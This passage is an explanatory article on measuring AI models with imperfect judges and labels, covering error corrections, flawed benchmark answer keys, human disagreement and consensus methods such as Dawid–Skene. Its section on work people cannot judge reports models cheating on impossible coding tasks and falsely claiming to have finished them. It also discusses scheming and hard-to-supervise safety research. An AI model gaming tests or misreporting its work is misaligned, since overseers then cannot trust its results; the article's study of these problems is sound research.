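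He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. On biology questions, Gemma was truly better by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
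|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw scores already ranked the wrong model higher. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by 0.38, the judge's J on Qwen's answers, gives about −33. The correction therefore more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 38. The interval did not reflect this because it accounted for chance but not for the wrong assumption.

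Fiedler also derives the size of the problem. If a team applies model B's error rates to model A, the bias in A's corrected score is

$$\frac{\theta_A\,(\text{sensitivity}_A - \text{sensitivity}_B) - (1-\theta_A)\,(\text{specificity}_A - \text{specificity}_B)}{J_B}$$

For Gemma this comes to −46 points. Prediction-powered inference does not avoid the division by J. With trusted labels from another model, it removes the bias only if its weight equals 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

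He recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. They clearly differed on biology, but on mathematics questions the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still failed. It put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were 0.3 points apart. The check can therefore reveal that the models shouldn't share a J, but passing it doesn't show that sharing is safe. It also requires trusted labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

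Weighted prediction-powered inference with separate samples did best across the four subjects tested, using no more trusted labels in total than the shared correction. On biology, it correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and its confidence interval did not contain the true difference. The judges in this experiment were weak, partly because they could not see the final answers, and a judge with a J near 0.9 would distort the results far less. But a team most needs a correction when the difference between models is small, and any remaining bias can then determine which model appears better.

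### When only bounds are known

If a team doesn't know a judge's exact error rates but is confident of a range for each, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a range for the true score. If the example judge reports 60%, with sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.65 and 0.75, the true score lies between 42% and 58%. Collecting more of the judge's labels will not narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

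When an event is rare, even tight bounds on a grader's error rates may not narrow the estimate of its frequency much. The safety grader discussed earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98, labels 2.9% of replies harmful when 1% actually are. If its owner knows only that the specificity is between 0.97 and 0.99, the true rate could be anything from zero to 2.1%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* finds the failure rate and the judge's true and false positive rates that together best explain all the labels, but it keeps the two judge rates within limits derived from the trusted labels. For example, if the judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers, the method would confine its true positive rate to roughly 0.86 to 0.93. These limits prevent a small, unlucky sample from producing implausible estimates of the judge's rates.

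On collections of toxic comments and unsafe replies, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with weighted prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version with separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when trusted labels were scarce.

The method can outperform unbiased ones because it accepts some bias in return for less variance. If the limits exclude the judge's true error rates, that bias remains however many labels the team collects. When failures are rare, the limit on the false positive rate matters most. At a failure rate of 2%, an error in that limit matters 49 times as much as an equal error in the limit on the true positive rate. Limits borrowed from another task are therefore risky, while limits estimated from the current trusted labels loosen when there are few labels.

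### Correcting the labels used for training

The same subtraction could correct for errors in AI preference labels when training a reward model. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to choices is a form of logistic regression, which prediction-powered inference covers. The developer would compute the training loss on a large set of AI preferences, then use a small random sample with both kinds of labels to compute the average loss under trusted labels minus the average loss under AI labels, and add that difference.

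Suppose an AI labeller picks the answer that agrees with a user's false belief in 62% of comparisons, while careful experts pick it in 38%. Uncorrected training gives the agreeing answer a lead of 0.5. With the correction, the penalty is lowest when that answer trails by 0.5, which matches the experts' choices.

Correcting a real reward model is harder than correcting an estimate of one average. The model has to learn from many kinds of comparison, and a few hundred trusted labels may contain hardly any examples of a particular bias. A large network could also memorise the trusted examples instead of learning the general correction. And the developer would need new trusted labels as training changed the policy's answers.

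## When the trusted labels are wrong

Every correction in the previous section moves an estimate towards the trusted labels, so any bias in those labels passes into the result. Suppose a model gets 50% of its answers right and the example judge gives it 60%. People check a random sample of 200 answers, 100 of which are correct, but they accept 110. The judge accepts 120. Compared with the people, the judge looks only five points too generous, so prediction-powered inference subtracts five points and reports 55%, which is five points too high. On average,

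$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate} + (\text{trusted rate} - \text{judge's rate}) = \text{trusted rate}$$

The judge's rate cancels out, whatever it was. The weighted version has the same expected value. Rogan–Gladen does too in large samples, if the judge's error rates come from a random sample of the same answers. More trusted labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 55%. A perfect judge would not help either, because it would give 50% and the correction would add five percentage points.

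A team's options depend on why the reference is wrong. It may contain mistakes that a careful expert could find, record one opinion where people reasonably differ, or come from people who cannot tell good work from bad.

### Mistakes in answer keys

A benchmark's answer key supplies the trusted labels used to score every model. Some of the highest error rates are in text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test whether a system can turn a question into a database query. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues had an AI agent run test queries against each database and report suspected errors, which SQL experts then checked. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD Mini-Dev items and 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public answers. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the query in the answer key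 also counts kindergarten.

The audit also counts ambiguous questions as errors, so not all of these items have a wrong answer. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev put the rate at 32.3%, so the figure depends on what auditors count as an error and how thoroughly they check.

Jin and colleagues also corrected 100 random items from the larger BIRD development set and rescored 16 agents on them. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and some agents moved by as many as nine places. A hundred items is a small sample for ranking 16 agents, but that does not fully explain the changes in rank. With the original answers, the ranking on these items had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32.

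It is hard to write a correct answer key for very hard questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test for leading models, in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Models helped check the questions, which could have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give.

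In programming benchmarks, tests take the place of an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. The auditors chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of the 500 tasks are flawed. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

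OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher put the share at 27.4%, and experienced engineers at 34.1%.

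Errors in an answer key can raise scores as well as lower them. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of them have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. A model may also have memorized details that the task leaves out. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter recalled from the software's release history.

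### Finding the mistakes

Benchmark labels rarely change after release, and later benchmarks often copy them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that errors in GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, had reappeared in newer collections. They searched for wrong labels using the answers of 114 models. If a label is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones, and if it is wrong, less often. They write the chance that model $m$ matches the label on item $i$ as

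$$P = c_i + \frac{d_i - c_i}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a match approaches $c_i$ for very weak models and $d_i$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each item twice, with $d_i = 1$ and with $d_i = 0$, and flag the item if $d_i = 0$ fits better.

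According to GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' verdicts, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. If those models all made the same mistake on a correctly labeled item, it would count as a successful detection.

A simple majority of models is much weaker evidence against an answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. Among the flagged questions that were checked further, the key was wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%.

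Known errors in an answer key can expose models that have learned the key. Land and Bikel found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. That model may have trained on the benchmark's items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

Audits of preference labels are less conclusive. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 191 test labels as wrong in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses. Two other models then reviewed the same pairs. At least two of the three models judged 118 of the labels wrong, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how sure they had to be before calling a label wrong. Some of these pairs may have no right answer.

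### When people disagree

Collecting many labels per item helps separate mistakes from real disagreement. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduces ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For most items, the labeller reads a short text and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Labellers had to pass tests on clear cases, so carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement.

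One text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original labellers said she must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said this did not follow. The original label was a mistake, and collecting more labels corrected it. Another text describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise. Asked whether the person is "falling to safety", 50 labellers said this follows and 50 said the text neither implies nor contradicts it, so another hundred labels would probably not settle the question.

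The new majority label differed from the original on 10.6%, 25.0% and 31.8% of the items from the three source collections. The two higher figures are for items that Nie and colleagues picked because only three of the five original labellers had agreed. The labels known to have changed make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets those items came from.

Better instructions would remove some of the disagreement. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) traces part of it to labellers not knowing whether to assume the text and the statement were about the same people and events. Safety labels vary too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two of its AI labellers disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

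Disagreement among people also makes an AI judge's agreement rate harder to interpret. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models differed from human labellers mostly on texts the humans also disagreed on. A judge that disagrees with the trusted label on such a text is not necessarily wrong.

### What counts as the true value

One response is to let the trusted labels define the target. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, call their human labels ground truth "not because they are noiseless, but because they define the target measurement process". They asked people to rate how much pairs of AI answers about an election differed, and took the average rating as the true value. On this view, the 55% in the opening example is correct, because the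 target is the share of answers that the labelers in that example would accept. This approach makes sense for a question such as how offensive readers find a comment, but it makes less sense for whether a program works, since the program can fail even if every reviewer approves it.

The other view is that labels estimate something beyond themselves. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that person $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

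$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true value, $\beta_j$ is error due to the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the person's usual tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary lapse. For subjective tasks they replace $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, which gives each person a separate truth.

Chew and colleagues tried both definitions of error on 500 items that four people had labelled and explained. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When an error meant a label that departed from the consensus, errors depended mostly on the item, and the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the labels themselves. When an error meant a label that its own author later rejected,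 errors depended almost entirely on the person and were slightly less common on ambiguous items. Four people are too few to measure differences between people precisely, but the choice of definition clearly changed which labels counted as mistakes.

How a team turns readers' ratings into trusted labels can also change a measured rate completely. Suppose 40% of readers find each of 100 comments toxic. If the team averages the ratings, the rate is 40%. If a majority decides, none of the comments is toxic, and if a policy counts any comment that at least 30% of readers find toxic, all of them are. Prediction-powered inference would return 40%, 0% or 100%, depending on which rule the team had used.

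Raters usually have to pick one option even when they find several reasonable, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI judge may break such ties differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate online comments for toxicity. The judge that scored best on the usual agreement check performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. They argue that forcing raters to pick one option also undermines prediction-powered inference, because it relies on the same human ratings.

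A team can avoid choosing a single answer by making the whole distribution of human labels the target. This standard is hard for AI judges to meet. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the combined votes of 32 models with the human labels in ChaosNLI. The combined votes came about as close to the human distribution as two to four randomly chosen human labels per item would.

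### Work that people cannot judge reliably

Sometimes a right answer exists but people cannot recognise it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this problem "systematic human error". AISI's *Cognitive Science* defines the problem for a model whose outputs have a true quality that someone could in principle discover. The model knows more about the task than the people who rate its outputs and any AI assistants that help them. The question is how to train the model to produce good outputs when the training signal comes from these raters.

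AISI lists possible remedies to test, such as weighting ratings by the raters' confidence, letting raters discuss their choices, and having two copies of the model argue against each other. An assistant could also help, but raters may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) applies the problem to plans to have AI agents do much of the research on making later models safe. This research should estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Nobody can safely measure this by putting the model where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the model.

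Bowkis and colleagues call that judgment a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Agents trained on human approval would tend to make the mistakes that people miss. The final estimate could then be convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested, and a human reviewer might not think to check for this. They also address the objection that science corrects itself, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". They answer that a wrong safety estimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

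A more hopeful argument is that models trained on checkable work will also do well on work that people cannot check. For instance, models already write well, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so this success is little evidence of how models will do on tasks where human judgment fails. Developers also cannot measure how well a skill carries over to a task they cannot grade.

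They accept that splitting a hard task into parts is useful whenever people judge the parts better than the whole. But some parts will still need difficult judgments, and combining the results requires knowing how the errors in the parts are related.

The argument is mostly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. These results show that models can produce misleading work, but not how much of it people miss, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

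### How training can make raters less accurate

Raters' error rates depend on the answers they see, and training changes those answers. Suppose raters accept every correct answer, 10% of obvious mistakes and 90% of subtle ones. The counts below are invented:

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 80 |
| Obvious mistakes | 45 | 5 |
| Subtle mistakes | 5 | 15 |
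| Accepted by raters | 59 | 94 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 18% | 70% |

The model has improved, but the raters now overstate its accuracy by 14 points instead of nine. Their specificity has fallen from 0.82 to 0.30, although they judge each kind of answer exactly as before. The model's true accuracy is 80%, and the raters put it at 94%. A team that applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old specificity would lower that score only to 93%.

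In experiments, dishonest human debaters have been able to exploit such weaknesses. AISI describes OpenAI studies from 2020 in which they could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. The researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to counter the ambiguity, but AISI notes that more recent debate experiments have not used it. The debaters misled their judges on purpose, so these studies do not show how often ordinary training on approval would lead a model to mislead its judges.

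### Learning from faulty labels

A strong model might still do better than the people who label its training data if it learned what they meant rather than their mistakes. Zhu and Kang's database experiment gives limited evidence on this. None of their models fully overcame the errors in the human answer keys, but the experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote the keys. A model could have lost accuracy because of those errors and still been more accurate than the people who made them.

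Their mathematics experiment shows damage that a single score can miss. The model trained on its own wrong answers beat the untrained one on first attempts, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts at each problem. Its responses were also 5% to 24% shorter than those of a model trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang suggest that rewarding the model for reasoning it already favoured led it to explore fewer alternatives.

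To study supervision on hard tasks, researchers need cases where someone knows the right answer but the supervisor does not. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that only experts can judge, and finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. Researchers would treat the experts' verdicts or the known results as trusted labels and measure how often supervisors accept wrong work, with and without help. Applying those error rates to work that no expert can judge would still require assuming that supervisors fail in similar ways there.

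## Combining labels of mixed quality

A team without reliable trusted labels can still collect several labels for each item and combine them with a consensus method. The simplest is majority vote, which gives careless and careful labellers equal weight. Other methods give accurate labellers more weight. Some of these can estimate who is accurate without any trusted labels, provided that the labellers do not tend to make the same mistakes.

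### Majority vote

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument for majority vote in 1785. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more accurate as the group grows through odd sizes, which avoid ties, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each labeller is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and among eleven, 92%.

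Below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, as in the earlier example of repeated calls to a judge that is usually wrong.

Equal accuracy matters too. Suppose labeller A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right in three cases:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- A and exactly one of the others are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
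- B and C are right and A is wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

These add up to 79%, so the team would do better to use A's labels alone. Adding a weaker voter lowers the group's average accuracy, but it also makes it easier for the group to outvote one member's mistake, and either effect can be larger. It would take a majority vote of about 40 independent labellers like B to match A's accuracy.

### Weighting the votes

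If a team knows the accuracies, it can do better than taking a majority vote or guessing whom to trust. Suppose yes and no are equally likely in advance, A says yes, and B and C say no. If the true answer is yes, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. Yes is therefore four times as likely as no, so A has an 80% chance of being right.

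In general, a yes from a labeller with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds of yes by $p/(1-p)$, and a no divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote:

$$\text{log-odds of yes} = \sum_{\text{said yes}} w_i - \sum_{\text{said no}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A's weight is 2.20, while B and C have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so A outvotes them and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. B and C never change the verdict, but the team should be 95% confident in it when both agree with A and 80% confident when both disagree. Six labellers like B would outvote A if they all disagreed with A.

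No rule makes fewer mistakes than this one when labellers are independent and their accuracies are known. Only a labeller who is right 50% of the time contributes nothing. A labeller who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so a yes from that labeller counts as evidence for no. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that such a labeller is exactly as useful as one who is right 70% of the time.

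A single weight per labeller is not enough if the labeller's sensitivity and specificity differ. If one true value is rare, the calculation should also start with odds that favour the more common value. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two labellers choose category 1 for an item, but they also wrongly put 40% and 30% of category 2 items in that category. A third, more accurate labeller chooses category 2. The majority label is category 1, but the probability that the item belongs there is only 11%.

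These calculations suggest keeping weak labellers and giving them small weights. Li tested this on four sets of answer pairs, using half of each set as trusted labels to fit the weights and calibrate the resulting probabilities. On RewardBench 2, the average penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) was 0.013 with only the five most accurate reward models and 0.006 with all 174. This is a small improvement, raising the typical probability given to the right answer from about 98.7% to 99.4%. Without calibration, dropping weak labellers sometimes worked better.

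### Accuracies from agreement alone

With three independent labellers, a team can estimate each one's accuracy just from how often they agree. Suppose half of the items are truly yes, and each labeller is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Score every yes as +1 and every no as −1, and multiply two labellers' scores for the same item. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for labellers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$

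$$\text{average product} = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1) = J_1 J_2$$

Youden's J appears here because sensitivity and specificity both equal $p$. A has a J of 0.8, and B and C have 0.2 each. The average product is therefore 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C.

Someone who sees only the labels can compute these three products and work backwards. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

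$$J_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04}} = 0.8, \qquad J_B = J_C = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.04}{0.16}} = 0.2$$

Adding one to each value and halving the result gives accuracies of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for both B and C. B and C each agree with A on 58% of items but with each other on only 52%, which shows that A is the best labeller.

With only two labellers, the accuracies are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited labels of this kind would not determine them. Two labellers give only one product of Js, and a product of 0.16 could come from Js of 0.8 and 0.2 or from two Js of 0.4.

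The method also needs many items when some labellers are weak. With 1,000 items, each average product has a standard error of about 0.03, almost as large as the 0.04 in the denominator. If the denominator came out at 0.02 by chance, A's estimated accuracy would be 107%. With 100,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.003.

If labellers lean towards yes or no, the team can subtract the product of their average scores before doing the same calculation, which gives each labeller's J. If yes and no are also unequally common, the team has to estimate the base rate too, which requires more information, such as the average product of all three scores.

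### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the patient's true response. The method handles any number of labellers and categories, and does not require every labeller to label every item.

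Suppose A, B and C label 100 answers, with the following results. The counts match what labellers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would produce on average, and in each row the majority label is yes for half the answers.

| Votes | Answers | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 | 98% | 95% |
| A and B against C | 24 | 82% | 90% |
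| A and C against B | 24 | 82% | 90% |
| B and C against A | 18 | 69% | 20% |

The algorithm alternates between estimating the labellers' accuracies and estimating the true values:

1. Start by treating the majority's verdict on each answer as true.
2. Estimate the accuracies. A is in the majority on 82 answers, and B and C on 76 each, so the first estimates are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. Half of the verdicts are yes, so the estimated base rate is 50%.
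3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each true value, as in the weighted vote. This gives the first-round column of the table.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each answer according to those probabilities. When B and C outvote A, the answer now counts as 0.69 of a success for B and for C, and 0.31 of a success for A. The new accuracies are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.70. The new base rate is the average probability of yes, which is still 50%.
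5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

At first, B and C appear fairly accurate because together they often form the majority. But they agree with each other less often than two accurate labellers would, so each round lowers the estimates of their accuracy. In the sixth round, the estimates make A's lone vote more likely to be right than B and C's shared vote. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure", and the estimates take several hundred rounds to reach 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A program that stopped after 100 rounds would put A at about 0.86.

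One accuracy estimate per labeller is enough in this example because the counts are symmetrical. The full method estimates how often each labeller gives each label to items of each true category. For yes/no labels, this means estimating sensitivity and specificity separately.

Dawid–Skene assumes conditional independence, meaning that labellers err independently once an item's true value is fixed. It also assumes that each labeller's error rates are the same for all items with the same true value. A judge that makes more mistakes on long answers violates the second assumption, even if no other labeller shares the problem.

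Most labellers must also be better than chance, because agreement alone cannot show which of two groups is right. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, but B and C have misread the instructions and are right only 20% of the time. Swapping yes and no in every true value would change these accuracies to 10%, 80% and 80% and explain the labels equally well. An algorithm that starts from the majority vote would reach this second explanation, so it would treat B and C as accurate and reverse A's votes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* applies Dawid–Skene to AI judges and uses agreement with the majority to decide which group of items to call positive.

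A few trusted labels can help establish how accurate each labeller is, and they are essential when there are only two labellers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine two language models' labels for code comments. It took the starting estimates from 400 human labels and assumed that the models were more often right than wrong. The results depend on both choices, because the accuracies of two labellers cannot be determined from their labels alone.

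### Difficult items, careless labellers and programs

Some items are hard for everyone. In GLAD, proposed in 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave each labeller a skill $\alpha$ and each item an easiness $\beta$:

$$P(\text{label is correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

A labeller with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time if the easiness is 0.25. Easiness is never negative, but skill can be if a labeller consistently gives the wrong answer. The fitting procedure again alternates between estimating the true values and estimating everything else. If a team already knows the true values of some items, it can hold them fixed, which improves the other estimates.

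In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The test favoured GLAD, which was built to account for differences in difficulty. Whitehill and colleagues also had online workers judge whether 160 photographs showed smiles of real enjoyment. GLAD agreed with two trained experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority vote agreed with them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 64%.

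MACE is a model for careless labellers. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that a person either gives the correct label or ignores the item, for example by always clicking the first option. The model estimates how often each person ignores the item and which labels they choose when they do. Someone who pays attention 80% of the time and otherwise clicks "yes" would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.8. The model assumes that people never make mistakes when they pay attention, which is unrealistic but leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

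MACE was more accurate than majority vote on two of three collections of crowdsourced labels (93% compared with 90%, and 94% compared with 93%), but no more accurate on the third, where the majority was already 99% right. It was more useful for finding good labellers. Its trustworthiness scores correlated with the labellers' true accuracy at 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a simple measure of how often each person agreed with the others. When Hovy and colleagues dropped the quarter of items with the least certain labels, accuracy was at least 98% on all three collections.

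A labeller can also be a program, such as a rule that marks a reply "unsafe" if it contains certain words and otherwise gives no label. The same kind of model can include such programs by skipping the missing votes, an approach known as weak supervision. But a program's errors are usually systematic, because it applies the same rule every time.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had GPT-4o write 30 programs that scored answers on qualities such as readability and factuality. They added programs to a panel of AI judges one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error on a validation set. Their method, which also models influences that several judges share, did best with eight programs added, when its error was 15% lower than majority vote's. Choosing the programs required trusted labels, so the result does not show that adding programs would help a team without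 such labels.

### Confidence and discussion

A rater's accuracy varies from item to item, and the rater may know when they are guessing. A team can therefore ask for a confidence rating with each label and weight the labels accordingly. If a rater is right 90% of the time when "sure" and 60% of the time when "unsure", their sure answers should get a weight of 2.20 and their unsure answers 0.41.

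These weights should come from the rater's record, not from stated confidence alone. Otherwise, a rater who claims to be 90% sure but is right 60% of the time would get more than five times the proper weight. AISI suggests giving less weight to a rater's less confident choices and to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

Letting raters talk to each other could help more, since one may have noticed something the others missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion exposes each person to a wider range of evidence and arguments, but it also makes people's judgments more alike. If three independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time. If they always agree after discussion, their shared answer must be right more than 65% of the time to improve on that vote. Collecting a private label from each rater before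 the discussion would let a team measure the change.

AISI's agenda states that confidence weighting makes pooled estimates more precise, and it cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues as evidence that discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy. It is unclear whether either would improve the ratings used to train AI models, and neither will reveal a mistake that none of the raters can recognise.

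### Tests on AI labels

Zhao and colleagues compared the standard consensus methods on six datasets, using panels of 11 to 20 small AI judges. The figures are the percentage of combined labels that matched the reference labels:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.7 | 73.4 |
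| PKU, safer answer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 67.1 | 73.5 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 58.0 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 70.6 |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on three datasets, by up to ten points, but lost by about 15 points on both PKU tasks. On those tasks it may have fitted a pattern of agreement other than the true labels, which can happen when judges share their errors. MACE beat majority vote on five of the six datasets. Averaging the judges' numerical scores, without first converting each to a yes or no, also beat it on five, by 0.8 to 8.3 points. Averaging is a crude form of confidence weighting, because a judge that gives an extreme score has more influence on the result.

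Learned weights gave smaller but steadier gains with stronger judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) combined the verdicts of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, using weights learned without trusted labels. Weighting raised accuracy from 80% to 82% at judging whether a passage answered a question, from 69% to 72% on toxic comments, and from 60% to 61% on summaries.

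Majority vote can also do worse than the best single AI model, as it did with the panel of A, B and C. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, had three small models answer questions in mathematics, science and common sense, as well as questions that invite popular misconceptions. A separate program learned to choose among their answers using features such as how similar the answers were. This program was 8.1 points more accurate than majority vote but only 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model, so majority vote was 3.5 points less accurate than that model. Training and tuning the program required 3,200 questions with known answers. A team with that many trusted labels could also use them to measure which model is best.

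### From combined labels to a rate

Combining labels usually makes each item's label more accurate, but the share of positive labels can still be badly biased. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and three independent judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. Their majority vote has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.896, so by the misclassification formula it marks 0.896 × 10% + 0.104 × 90%, or about 18%, of the replies as harmful.
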